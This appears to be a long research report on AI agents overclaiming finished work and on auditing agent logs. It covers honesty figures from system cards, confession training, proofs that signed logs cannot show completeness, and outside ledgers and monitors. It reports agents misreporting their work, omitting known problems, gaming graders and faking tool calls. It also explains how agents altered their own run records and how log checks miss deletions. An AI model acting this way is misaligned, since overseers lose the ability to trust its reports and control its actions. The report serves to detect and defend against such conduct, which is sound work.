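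The developers' own figures, published in system cards that describe a model's capabilities and risks, are more encouraging. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports that the new model is less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim to have completed a task. Anthropic also ran a classifier over training episodes to flag final reports that contradicted what the model had done. On a shared set of training environments, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6, the oldest model in the comparison, and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, cites a larger improvement from Anthropic's June card, in which 4.6% of Fable 5's code summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% of Sonnet 4.6's.

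In Anthropic's full training mix, the classifier flagged Fable 5 in 0.20% of episodes. On OverclaimBench, the same model overclaimed in 39 runs out of 100. Both figures can be right because they measure different things. Anthropic's classifier is designed to flag only clear-cut cases, and the training mix presumably includes many tasks that the model finishes, leaving it nothing to overclaim. OverclaimBench consists of jobs that tempt agents to stop early, so a manager who plans to hand over long, tedious reviews should give it more weight.

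For OpenAI, Smyth and colleagues report that the GPT-5.6 card lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours the company found in coding traffic.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) studied 44 model versions on tasks where a faulty test contradicted the instructions, and checked whether the final report mentioned the conflict. Among agents that didn't cheat, a keyword search found a mention in 54.6% of reports from versions released before July 2026 and 87.2% from later ones. GPT-6.1 Sol disclosed the conflict in 87% of its reports and Claude Opus 5 in all 60. After correction for disclosures the search had missed, the disclosure rate was about 51% for agents that cheated and 83% for the others.

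This looks like progress, but it may not carry over to unread files. Opus 5 had a perfect record here and still claimed a full review in 36 of its 100 OverclaimBench runs. An agent runs into a faulty test as it works, but nothing draws its attention to a file it hasn't opened. Anthropic doesn't treat the problem as solved. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that testers found the models communicated more clearly, but its *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* still gives advice on turns that end before the work is done.

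### Why agents overclaim

Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations, both about training, but test neither. One is that graders reward apparent success. During reinforcement learning, a model produces an attempt, a grader scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A grader that sees only the final message can't distinguish a full review from a confident description of one, and the description takes far less work to produce. A report that lists 59 files as unread might even score worse. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI gave this explanation for its o3 model's false claims about its own actions.

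The best experimental support comes from OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), in which OpenAI deliberately trained a model against a weak judge. The model's scores from that judge rose, while its accuracy, as measured by a stronger evaluator, fell. Models also think about graders even when they haven't been told there is one. Anthropic found such reasoning in most long coding episodes at the start of Mythos 5.1's reinforcement learning, although it doesn't believe that most of these cases involved gaming the grader.

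Showing the grader the whole log would help, but agents may then try to mislead the grader by falsifying the log. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their records, and in at least 96 of about 1,300 runs they clearly faked tool calls.

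The other explanation is goal misgeneralisation, where a model learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it later. If the training tasks were short enough that models always did the work they reported, "finish the job" and "report that the job is finished" would have earned the same rewards. The difference would only show up on longer jobs, where finishing takes a lot of work. METR's finding that cheating was concentrated in its hardest tasks fits both explanations equally well.

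After o3, OpenAI tried to fix this problem by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but their reports were misleading in 93.6% of the reviews they left incomplete. Perhaps the models learned to admit when a task is impossible, but not when they have stopped early on a possible one.

Another, simpler cause may be that nothing in the agent's context draws attention to the unfinished work. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026) gave models 1,024 tasks in which a tool returned nothing usable. Overall, 14.10% of responses were dishonest: they either asserted a value the tool hadn't supplied or declined while citing an invented rule or limitation. No responses were dishonest when the tool's status read "error", but as many as 45.3% were when it read "ok" and the value was missing,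 corrupted or otherwise unusable. An unopened file doesn't produce an error either, but a harness could count the files opened and insert a line such as "41 of 100 files opened" before the agent writes its report. The study's results suggest that this would help, and it would be easy to try.

But inattention can't fully explain these omissions. An agent that opened one proof out of 240 could easily have noticed that it hadn't opened the rest. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), two model judges agreed that the agent had recognised the conflict between a test and the specification in its reasoning in 454 of 467 episodes of cheating. Models varied widely in what they then told the user. So an agent can know about a problem and leave it out of its report, although that alone doesn't establish that it meant to deceive.

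### Asking for a confession

If a model is under pressure to make its final report look successful, one remedy is to ask it for a separate account that is free of that pressure. In OpenAI's method, the model first gives its ordinary answer. A system message then requests a confession, which must list the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have satisfied, assess whether it satisfied each one, and note any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. This score never affects the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it took a shortcut.

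OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. As worded, this is a share of all answers, not just those that broke an instruction. The model would have concealed 8.8% of its misbehaviour if it misbehaved in half of its answers, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them. The figure is good news either way, but a manager needs to know what share of misbehaviour the model conceals to judge how far to trust a confession that reports none.

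The weak-judge experiment is more encouraging. OpenAI trained the confessions against the same weak judge as the answers, yet the confessions became more honest as the answers got worse. By the end, the model confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it hadn't complied. OpenAI theorizes that telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a story that will satisfy a judge. It describes the work as a proof of concept with small-scale training.

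A confession is still a self-report. It comes from the same model, working from the same context, so it can't include what the model failed to notice. OpenAI found that nearly all the missed confessions occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Confessions can also leave things out because they are organised around instructions. The accounts agent might correctly confirm that it had matched every invoice and never mention the one it deleted, unless it recognised that the deletion broke an implicit rule.

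Asking for a second account without the training works much less well. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, GPT-5.6 Sol answered questions about 100 logs in which a search was still pending, and attached a structured record with a section for unresolved items. When asked directly about 110 logs of this kind, the model recognised that data was missing in all of them. Yet in 70 of the 100 records, it stated that nothing was unresolved. The other 30 records mentioned the pending search, but so did the answers they accompanied, so the record never disclosed a pending search that the answer had left out. An instruction to be honest helped more, cutting the number of answers that ignored the pending search from 73 to 9, although most of the others still relied on the old data and only added a caveat.

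A model can also confess to things it hasn't done. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about traits that nobody had trained into them. Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed to four of these traits, including inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model with no planted fault gave a specific, alarming confession that took most of its details from the question. Both results concern general traits, not logged actions, but they suggest that reviewers should ask open questions and treat each confession as a lead to check.

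Training a model for honesty might also change how it does its main work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting an honest persona in an adapter, a small set of additional weights that is switched off while the model works. Turning the adapter on afterwards gives a second account from a differently trained model, which is better than asking the same model twice but still isn't an independent record of what happened.

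A manager doesn't need a confession to find out how many files on a fixed list went unopened, because a program can count them from the log for less money and with fewer errors. Confessions are more useful for what a log doesn't show, such as an ambiguous instruction or a guess presented as fact. If the accounts agent wasn't sure which of two suppliers had sent an invoice and picked one, the log would show an ordinary accounting entry, and only the agent could reveal that it had guessed.

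## Why a signed log cannot prove that it is complete

Comparing a report with the tool-call log can only reveal actions that the log recorded and the report left out. A signature or hash chain can't rule out actions missing from both, and this can be proved in a few lines.

### Three possible verdicts

Zhao and colleagues start with a claim that an organisation makes about its agent, such as that it followed policy P-7 whenever it emailed an attachment to an outsider in March. Before anyone opens a record, the auditor and the organisation agree on the policy, the actions and period to check, the records to use and who writes each one. The auditor then reaches one of three verdicts. The claim is *supported* if there is evidence that the records include every action in scope and that each one complied. It is *contradicted* if the records establish that at least one action in scope broke the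 policy. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

The proofs use a simple model. The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and can sign them. It may leave out an action, but it never records one it didn't take. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party can't alter or forge those records.

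A rule for reaching verdicts is *sound* if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one. A rule that always returned "undecidable" would be sound but useless, so we need to know when a sound rule can return anything else.

### Two histories with the same records

Suppose the accounts agent's log and its report list the same three emails to suppliers, and the manager wants to know whether the report lists every email the agent sent. The agent may have sent only those three, or it may also have sent a fourth that the harness didn't log and the agent didn't report. Everything the manager can read would be the same in both cases, so her rule must return the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong if there was a fourth email, and "contradicted" would be wrong if there wasn't, so the rule must return "undecidable".

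The central lemma in Zhao and colleagues' argument is that if two possible histories leave the same records and the claim is true in only one of them, a sound rule must return "undecidable".

The coverage result follows from the lemma. If, whatever the agent did, it could also have taken one more action that broke the policy without changing any independent record the auditor reads, then a sound rule can never return "supported". This condition always holds when the auditor reads only the audited party's records. If the claim is false, "supported" is the wrong verdict. If the claim is true, the same records could have come from a history in which the agent also took the extra action and left it out of its own records. The claim is false in that history, so the lemma applies.

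Signatures and hash chains can't reveal an action that was never logged. If an agent sends an email and the harness doesn't record it, the log has the same valid signatures and hashes as it would if the email had never been sent. *Auditable Agents* (2026) grades the integrity of agent logs on four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Moving a log from the lowest level to the highest does not reveal such omissions.

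Dai and colleagues confirmed this on a real harness. They added a hash chain to the coding tool aider's own record and made aider leave out the model's reply in 14 runs, and the chain still verified in all 14.

*Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a quite different system, a monitor that checks a group of machines using the messages they send. If an adversary can suppress messages, and evidence of a violation has to come from at least two machines, no monitor can always give a correct, definite verdict by a deadline. The proof also compares two histories that look the same to the monitor.

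The third verdict is older. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, treated each fact in an incomplete log as true, false or unknown. Their algorithm checks what it can and returns the part of the policy that needs more information. This works well if the missing records are merely late, but an entry that the harness never wrote will not arrive.

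### The fourth email

Zhao and colleagues work through an example with invented records. A firm's agent summarises documents and emails them to outsiders. Under policy P-7, a signed-in person must approve each outside email with an attachment before the agent sends it. An authorization server records the approval as a *grant*, which lists the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. The auditor has the agent's log, the server's log of grants and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

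| Email | What the records contain | Verdict on this email |
|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | All three logs agree, and the approval came before the email | Meets the policy |
| tx-23 | The gateway logged the delivery; the agent's log has only a confirmation in its chat window; the complete grant log has no matching grant | Violates the policy |
| tx-31 | The agent's log names no grant, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable |
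| The fourth email | The gateway logged the delivery; the agent's signed log has no entry for it; no grant matches | Undecidable |

In the last row, a signed log that passes every check has three emails and the gateway's log has four. The account is shared, and the gateway's log doesn't identify who was using it. The agent may have sent the extra email by a route that the harness doesn't log, or the harness may have dropped the entry. A person at the firm may also have sent it, in which case the claim about the agent's emails isn't affected. The records fit all three explanations, so the lemma applies again, and the mismatch doesn't prove that the signed log omits an email the agent sent.

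If the gateway also recorded which program sent each message, the auditor could tell whether the agent sent the document. An even simpler fix is to give the agent an account that nobody else can use. Any firm that wants to check its agent's emails should do this before paying for signed logs. Even when the result is "undecidable", the firm should find out who sent the document, because it went outside the firm with no matching approval.

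### Why refuting a claim is easier than supporting it

Email tx-23 disproves the claim about March, even if every other email complied. The gateway's log and the agent's own entry show that the agent sent it, and the complete grant log shows that nobody approved it. To support the claim, the auditor would need evidence about every email, including any she has no reason to suspect exists.

A refutation that depends on something being absent can still fail. No surviving record contains a grant for tx-31, but the lost hour of records may have contained one. This is less of a problem when refuting a claim of full reporting, because the manager has the whole report and can check whether an action is missing from it. If the gateway's log contains one email that certainly came from the accounts agent and the report doesn't mention it, the report is incomplete.

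No number of matching entries can prove that a log is complete. In the shift of 200 actions, the manager could find that all 135 shared entries match and still learn nothing about the five actions missing from both logs.

She might still be able to support a narrower claim, such as "the report lists every email the agent sent outside the firm". Suppose the firm's network blocks all outgoing mail except through the gateway, and only the agent can use its email account. The gateway's log would then contain any email that the report omitted, so she could support the claim by checking that every email logged from that account is in the report. She would need to word the claim carefully, since a narrow claim can also leave out the actions that matter.

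That argument depends on how the network is set up, which no one can verify from either log. According to a draft internet standard quoted in *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026), whether every relevant action left a record is a question that "no check of records can answer". Someone has to inspect the network or try to get around the gateway.

The robot experiments of Kekatos and colleagues illustrate what can happen when a monitor ignores this asymmetry. Their test runs contained nine incidents. Separate monitors on each robot missed all nine, and a central monitor that treated its evidence as complete gave a false all-clear on three. A monitor that changed "no violation" to "unknown" whenever evidence was missing gave no false all-clears. In a related test, it returned "unknown" at 26 of 69 checks, which is a serious drawback but much better than giving a false all-clear.

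### When a log loses its newest entries

A hash chain can also fail to reveal that someone deleted the newest entries after the harness wrote them. As *BioFirewall* (2026) notes, the first part of a valid chain is also a valid chain. If someone deletes entries 161 to 180 from the accounts agent's log, entry 160 becomes the last, and every remaining link is still correct.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested this in *Agent Flight Recorder* by deleting entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. A plain hash chain exposed nine of the deletions and missed only the one at the end. But the 90% detection rate is not reassuring, because anyone who wants to hide a recent action can delete its entry and every later one undetected.

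A log can also lose entries by accident. Shaw studied a service that decides whether an agent's tool calls may run and adds each decision to a hash chain. In one experiment, Shaw set the database to confirm each entry before saving it to disk, then killed the database. Over five runs, seven decisions that had already reached the client disappeared from the log, at least one in each run, but all five chains still verified. Shaw could find the losses only because the client kept its own list of the decisions it had received.

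The usual protection is to give another party a checkpoint, which consists of a copy of the latest fingerprint and the number of entries so far. Once an outside auditor has the checkpoint for entry 150, nobody can pass off a log of 140 entries as complete.

Entries written after the latest checkpoint are still unprotected, and *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) excludes them from its guarantee. In the logs that Shaw exported, the latest checkpoint sometimes left out as many as several hundred recent events. More frequent checkpoints shorten this unprotected period. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculate that, at one event per second, it lasts 100 seconds with a checkpoint every 100 events and 10 seconds with a checkpoint every 10. But even a checkpoint after every entry would not reveal an email that was never logged. Bindschaedler and colleagues state explicitly that completeness is not a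 goal of their system.

Some logging systems try to prevent such deletions without an outside party. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) describes a method in which each new authentication code covers the whole log so far, and the logger deletes the previous code. An intruder who cuts off the end of the log can't recreate the earlier code. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) uses changing keys and combined codes for a similar purpose. These methods help against someone who breaks in later, but they don't constrain the log's own writer, which could keep an old code or never write the entry.

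Numbering the entries can also reveal losses, as long as each action gets its number before its record can go missing. If the harness numbers entries as it writes them, an email it fails to log uses up no number, and the log runs 1, 2, 3 with no gap. *HANSARD* (2026) instead proposes separate recorders that number what passes through each channel. A missing entry then leaves a gap, but only in channels that have a recorder.

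Even when entries are numbered, losing the last one leaves no gap. Kekatos and colleagues deal with this by having each robot regularly send the highest number it has used. Without these messages, traffic fell by less than 7%, but 25 of 72 checks gave a false all-clear. The method still depends on each robot numbering its own events honestly.

### If the assumptions fail

The assumption that the audited party never invents entries is optimistic. In the incident METR investigated, agents faked tool calls in at least 96 runs. In 14 further runs, Dai and colleagues made aider add a sentence to its record that the model had never produced, and the hash chain verified on all of those too.

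The impossibility results still hold if agents can invent entries, because more histories then fit the same records, and the one with the omitted action is still among them. Refutation becomes harder, however. For tx-23, the gateway's log shows only that someone sent the email from a shared account, and only the agent's own entry establishes that the agent sent it. If the agent could have invented that entry, the email becomes undecidable too. Comparing totals also stops working, since an agent that omits one email and invents another produces a log with the right number of entries.

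The independent writer can also fail. If the gateway sometimes loses entries, the absence of an email from its log no longer shows that nobody sent one, so the auditor can't return "supported" for the affected period. She can still use the surviving entries to refute a claim. Losing entries for one afternoon also need not invalidate the verdicts for the whole month. Kekatos and colleagues attach to each verdict the latest time up to which the evidence is complete, and an auditor could do the same.

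An independent record can also be accurate but easy to misread. Shaw's service recorded 287 decisions that never reached the client, and a client that blocks unanswered calls would not have run them. An entry marked "allowed" therefore doesn't prove that the action took place. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that each outside service sign a receipt for the calls it receives. A receipt would be better evidence that a call happened, but a valid receipt doesn't show that the agent's owner has all the other receipts.

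Dai and colleagues built a harder case, in which a harness changed the output of a failing test to a pass before the model saw it. Their outside record of the model's messages accurately reproduced the false result. A separate record of the processes that had run revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

A valid seal doesn't change the probability of an omission, so it doesn't help an auditor judge whether a log is complete, even if the auditor needs only a probability rather than certainty. Let *p* be the chance that the harness failed to log something during a shift. The seal is valid whether or not this happened, so after checking it the chance is still *p*. For example, if one shift in ten has an omission, so does one in ten of the shifts with a valid seal.

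A second record can change the odds. If comparing it with the log would expose an omission with probability *d*, and it raises no false alarms, then after a comparison that finds nothing the chance of an omission is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

Dai and colleagues found 29 of 30 planted omissions in runs for which they had fixed their checking rules in advance. With *d* = 29/30 and *p* = 0.1, the chance falls from 10% to about 0.4%. This reduction applies only to omissions like the planted ones, where the outside record held the missing item. If an action bypasses both records, *d* is zero and the chance remains *p*.

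Estimates of this kind can also look more precise than they are. With the safer database setting, Shaw found that none of 125,112 decisions were missing. If these were independent trials, this would mean with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 42,000 decisions are lost. But losses cluster in the few hundred milliseconds around a failure, so Shaw argues for counting failures rather than decisions, and most kinds of failure occurred only five times. At the same confidence level, five crashes without a loss are compatible with losing something in up to 45% of crashes.

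## Comparing the agent's log with records it did not write

A second record can reveal an unlogged action only if it comes from a point the action passed through. When the accounts agent changes a supplier's bank details, the model provider sends the harness a reply containing the tool call. The harness sends the call to the gateway, which passes it over the network to the accounting system. The accounting system logs the request and updates a row in its database. A firm can keep or obtain a record at each of these points, and each record has different gaps.

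### Where to get a second record

| Record | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model-provider traffic | Tool calls the model requested, and the results it received | Whether a call ran; what a script did by itself |
| Gateway log | Calls that passed through, with arguments and results | Calls by other routes; calls the harness refused |
| Network traffic | Hosts contacted, times, and bytes sent | Encrypted contents; work done on the machine itself |
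| Operating-system events | Programs started, files opened and connections made, including by scripts | The purpose of each event; what happened inside a remote service |
| Receiving service's log | Requests that reached that service | Other services; who was using a shared account |
| End state | Results that remain | Reads; anything overwritten, undone or deleted |

The provider's copy of the model traffic is good evidence because the firm's own staff cannot alter it. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched the researchers' own outside record byte for byte. But this traffic shows what the model requested, which may differ from what happened. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) points out that a harness may never dispatch a requested command, and may not return all of its output. A firm can also capture the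 traffic itself with a proxy, but Holmwood (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, warns that certificate checks, varying protocols and frequent updates make this hard to maintain.

A monitor elsewhere on the network can't read the messages. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu et al., 2026) describes this problem on shared scientific computers, where an agent's requests to its model are encrypted and explicitly permitted. The monitor can still list the hosts the agent contacted, which is sometimes enough to justify an alert. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola et al., 2026) cites a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which an agent uploaded data to a public paste site without authorisation, solely to get a URL it could cite.

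A gateway records arguments and results, but one entry can stand for many actions. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) gave an agent a tool that runs a script of operations in one call. The agent took 86% of its 1,283 actions this way. The harness and the gateway each logged one call per script.

Operating-system events can show what a script did. AgentSpy runs the agent in an isolated virtual machine and records the system calls and network traffic of every process the agent starts. Bühler and colleagues tested it on 77 tasks, repeating each one three times. In 18% of the tasks where all three runs passed their tests, the agent did something unrelated to the task, and in 7% it read the benchmark's grading files. Checking only whether the result was correct would have missed both behaviors.

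Recording only shell commands is simpler, but according to *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), it misses an agent's built-in tools for reading, editing and searching files, which never go through the shell. The paper fills this gap by adding the agent's own event stream, but the agent's software writes that stream, so it isn't an independent record. Claude Code and Codex can also send telemetry to a monitoring server. A copy on another machine is useful if someone later edits the original, but it isn't independent either, because the agent's software writes the telemetry too.

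For the accounts agent, the best place to start is probably the logs of the mail server and the accounting system. All five material actions were changes or messages in those services, so they should appear there whichever route the agent took. The firm may already keep these logs, in which case it only needs to make sure the agent has its own account.

The end state is even easier to obtain, but it can lack evidence of many of the agent's actions. Theodoro recorded agents on a mix of tasks in which later tickets corrected, reversed or deleted earlier work, and the end state held no trace of about 40% of their actions. Theodoro chose the mix to produce roughly that share, so the figure isn't an estimate for ordinary work.

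### From system events to actions

Operating-system records are the most detailed of these and the hardest to use. Holmwood recorded process starts and stops during a Claude Code session with a single tool call and got about 900 events, none of which carried the tool call's identifier. Recording file activity would have produced far more events. The manager wants to know whether the agent looked at the payroll folder and why, but the operating system records only that a certain process opened a certain file.

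Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, published an early design for closing this gap. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets small, pre-checked programs run inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. AgentSight copies the model traffic on the agent's machine, where it is unencrypted, and separately records events such as programs starting and files opening. It then links a model reply to later events using three clues:

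- The event came from the agent's process or one of its descendants.
- It happened soon after the reply, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- It involved a file name, web address or command that also appeared in the reply.

A second language model checks the linked events for anything suspicious. In one test, linking reduced 521 events to 37. Across three coding tasks, AgentSight increased running time by an average of 2.9%.

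These clues fail when an agent leaves something to run later. Suppose the accounts agent writes a script that emails payment reminders and schedules it for six the next morning. The system's scheduler will start the script, so the new process won't be a descendant of the agent, and by then the model's reply will be many hours old.

Two later systems instead mark whatever the agent touches. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a process inherits the mark of the process that started it. A marked process passes its mark to any file it writes, and the file passes the mark to any process that reads it. The reminder script would therefore still carry the mark in the morning. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) goes further by giving each exchange with the model its own label, so a reviewer could trace the morning's emails to the request that led to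 them. In a test, AgentLoupe traced a scheduled job's network connection to the exchange in which the agent had created the job. It increased the running time of three tasks by between 4.5% and 8.0%.

Marks can also spread too far. When a process ends, Agent-Warden links its parent to everything the process was linked to, even if no data passed between them. Cui and colleagues chose this rule to avoid losing short-lived processes. A false link makes the agent's log appear to omit an action the agent never took, which wastes a reviewer's time. A missing link is worse, because it removes a real action from the comparison. Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often AgentLoupe makes either error, and they tested its tracing on only two cases.

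A simpler way to separate the agent's activity from everyone else's is to run the agent on its own machine, as AgentSpy does. The reviewer still has to work out which tool call each event belongs to, but not whether the event is related to the agent.

### Matching entries in both directions

To compare two logs, the manager needs a linkage rule for determining when entries in each describe the same action. The best rule matches entries by a shared ID. Each tool call already has an ID, and Holmwood found the same ID in the network traffic and in Claude Code's telemetry. If the harness passes this ID to the gateway, both logs can include it. Matching by order is much less reliable. *AgentTriage* (2026) explains that an event from a retry, a parallel task or a late result can appear right after an unrelated call.

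Without a shared ID, the manager has to match entries by service, operation, target and approximate time. This works well for an email to a named supplier at 10:40, but badly for routine searches. If the agent runs the same inbox search five times in a minute and the gateway logs four, she can tell that one is missing but not which one. She should also match each entry only once, or a single logged search could account for all five.

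She then traces the gateway's 150 entries to the agent's log and finds 15 possible omissions. Tracing the agent's 180 entries to the gateway's log leaves 45 to verify. She also needs to compare the details of the 135 matched pairs, because two entries can share an ID and still name different bank accounts.

### Innocent causes of a mismatch

The manager should rule out ordinary faults before she suspects the agent. The 15 entries that only the gateway has could have several innocent causes:

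- The harness crashed after it sent the call but before it wrote the entry.
- A call timed out and the harness sent it again, so the gateway logged two calls and the harness one.
- The harness acted for its own purposes. In one of Holmwood's runs, Claude Code's harness started 26 processes that its telemetry didn't mention, including git commands and a search for other editors on the machine.
- A person or another program used the agent's account. This is one of three explanations that Zhao and colleagues leave open for the fourth email in their example.
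- The two clocks differ, so an action near the end of the shift falls inside one log's period and outside the other's.

If none of these fits, the agent may have used a route that the harness doesn't log, or someone may have removed entries. Theodoro notes that agents have sometimes altered the records of their own runs, so she can't rule out that entries were removed.

The 45 entries that only the agent's log has could also be innocent:

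- The harness refused the call. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) takes such calls from the harness's session log, because they never reach the tool service.
- The harness accepted the call but never sent it.
- The call reached the service by a route that skips the gateway.
- The gateway lost its entry. Shaw cites a gateway whose first audit queue silently lost data in production.

The suspicious explanation is that the entry describes something that never happened.

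Logging software can lose many entries without any tampering. Theodoro shut down the relays that carry log entries for 15 to 45 seconds during runs of about two minutes, with all the software at its default settings. One telemetry log missed 19% of actions on average and another missed 30%. One log's software stopped retrying batches it couldn't deliver, and the other's skipped lines written while its relay was down.

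The manager usually needs a third record to choose between these explanations. If one of the 45 entries is an invoice, she can look for it in the accounting system. If it is an inbox search, there may be no other record of it, and she should then record the mismatch as unresolved.

The pattern of mismatches can help too. If all the missing entries come from the same five minutes, the likely cause is an outage. But suppose the gateway's log has both changes of bank details and the agent's log has neither. If the harness lost 15 of the gateway's 150 entries at random, the chance that both changes would be among them is

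15/150 × 14/149 = 0.0094

or about 1%. This would justify a closer look, though the cause might simply be that this type of call crashes the harness. The calculation is only fair if she decided to check bank details before she saw the mismatches, because with enough types of action, some will look unusual by chance.

### How well an outside record works

The best test of this approach is the *Hearsay* study of September 2026, in which Dai and colleagues compared reading a harness's record closely with checking it against an outside record. They ran five coding harnesses (aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent) on fourteen tasks. Eight recreated failures from real production incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of coding problems. Each harness did each task twice with Claude Sonnet 5, for 140 runs. Dai and colleagues then repeated these runs with DeepSeek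 V4 Pro and did 84 more with GPT-5.5 on three of the harnesses.

All five harnesses are among the sixteen frameworks where only the harness writes the record. Thirteen of the sixteen keep nothing an outsider could check, and the other three keep only an audit log that the running software writes about itself.

Close reading helped explain what had gone wrong. With the record from the Claude runs, three models identified the fault in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the finished code. But the same models were poor at noticing false records. Dai and colleagues copied 115 records and removed, rewrote or added one entry in each copy. Readers then judged the originals and the copies separately.

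| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Clean originals called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini also called two in five clean records altered, which makes its 85% detection rate less impressive. These rates apply to careful changes. Dai and colleagues revised their editing script five times, until a strong model comparing both versions side by side did no better than chance at picking out the altered one.

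Omissions were especially hard to spot. In a separate test on aider's records, Claude labeled 7 of 14 records with a missing reply as unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 complete ones. DeepSeek gave that label to 8 of 14 incomplete records and 11 of 14 complete ones. Neither model could tell incomplete records from complete ones, so asking a model whether a log looks complete is close to useless.

The outside record, which Dai and colleagues call a ledger, covers two things a harness can't avoid doing. A proxy logs every message between the harness and the model, and a monitor logs every process that starts and every file that changes. A program then compares the ledger with the harness's record and looks for events that appear in only one of them. This comparison detected all 28 omissions and additions that Dai and colleagues had planted in aider's records, whereas aider's hash chain had detected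 none.

That was the easiest test, because the researchers knew what they had changed. In two harder tests, the program received one record at a time, without the original to compare it with.

| Runs | Altered records found | Clean records flagged as containing false entries |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, five record formats | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5, rules fixed before the runs | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

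Most of the 37 false alarms occurred because the last tool result in a run never goes back to the model, so the ledger's copy of the model traffic didn't contain it. With exemptions for this and similar cases, the program flagged only one clean record, but the researchers had written some of those exemptions after seeing the records. The GPT-5.5 test is more convincing because they fixed every rule and exemption in advance. In that test, the search for omissions also flagged 15 of the 84 unaltered records, but SWE-agent had left real gaps in those 15.

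Among the 365 unaltered records, the program found 33 (9%) that would have misled a reader, even though no one had tried to hide anything. Nearly all 33 came from SWE-agent.

The study also shows why each ledger entry should match only once. Dai and colleagues asked a model that knew the rules to add false entries that would pass the check. All 65 attempts with new wording failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence passed. Allowing each ledger entry to match only once fixed this, although the stricter rule wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from cline.

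The results may not carry over to longer or different work, since every task was a coding job of at most seven minutes. They also depend on a ledger that the harness couldn't bypass. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the logging proxy was the only way out of the agent's network. The accounts firm's gateway, by contrast, recorded only 15 of the 20 actions missing from the agent's log, so even perfect matching would find three quarters of the omissions.

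### Checking reports against an outside monitor

Researchers can also compare an outside record directly with the agent's report. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models simple data tasks in a folder with a planted file. If the agent's work loaded that file in place of a standard Python library, the file ran unwanted but harmless code. A monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every change to the relevant files.

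The code ran in 62 of 90 trials. Only 13 of those trials ended with a report that mentioned the problem, and 3 of the 13 reports denied that the code had run. In those three trials, the independent records showed 2, 6 and 19 executions. In 52 of the 62 trials (84%), the agent either did not report the problem or falsely denied that the code had run.

The agent was usually aware of a risk when its report left out the problem. In 46 of the 62 trials, it wrote something during the run that showed this awareness, and in at least 33 of those the report didn't mention the problem. The end state was also an unreliable record of what happened. The code left a marker file when it ran, but in 10 of the 62 trials the agent had deleted or overwritten the file by the end.

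### Sequence numbers

A reviewer can sometimes detect missing entries without a second log, by looking for gaps in the numbering. Suppose 160 of the accounts agent's 200 actions reach the gateway, which numbers each one on arrival. Its log ends up with 150 entries, and the highest number is 157. The number of entries missing from within the log is

157 − 150 = 7

Entries 158 to 160 were lost from the end of the log, so they left no gap in the numbering. The other 40 actions never reached the gateway and never got a number. The gaps therefore reveal only 7 of the 50 actions missing from the gateway's log.

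If the gateway separately reports the last number it issued, the manager can subtract 150 from 160 to get all ten lost entries. Without that number, she should at least look closely at the end of the log. In *Parsing the Stream* (2026), a program matched 3,669 of 3,671 tool calls with their results, and the two it couldn't match were both at the end of a file.

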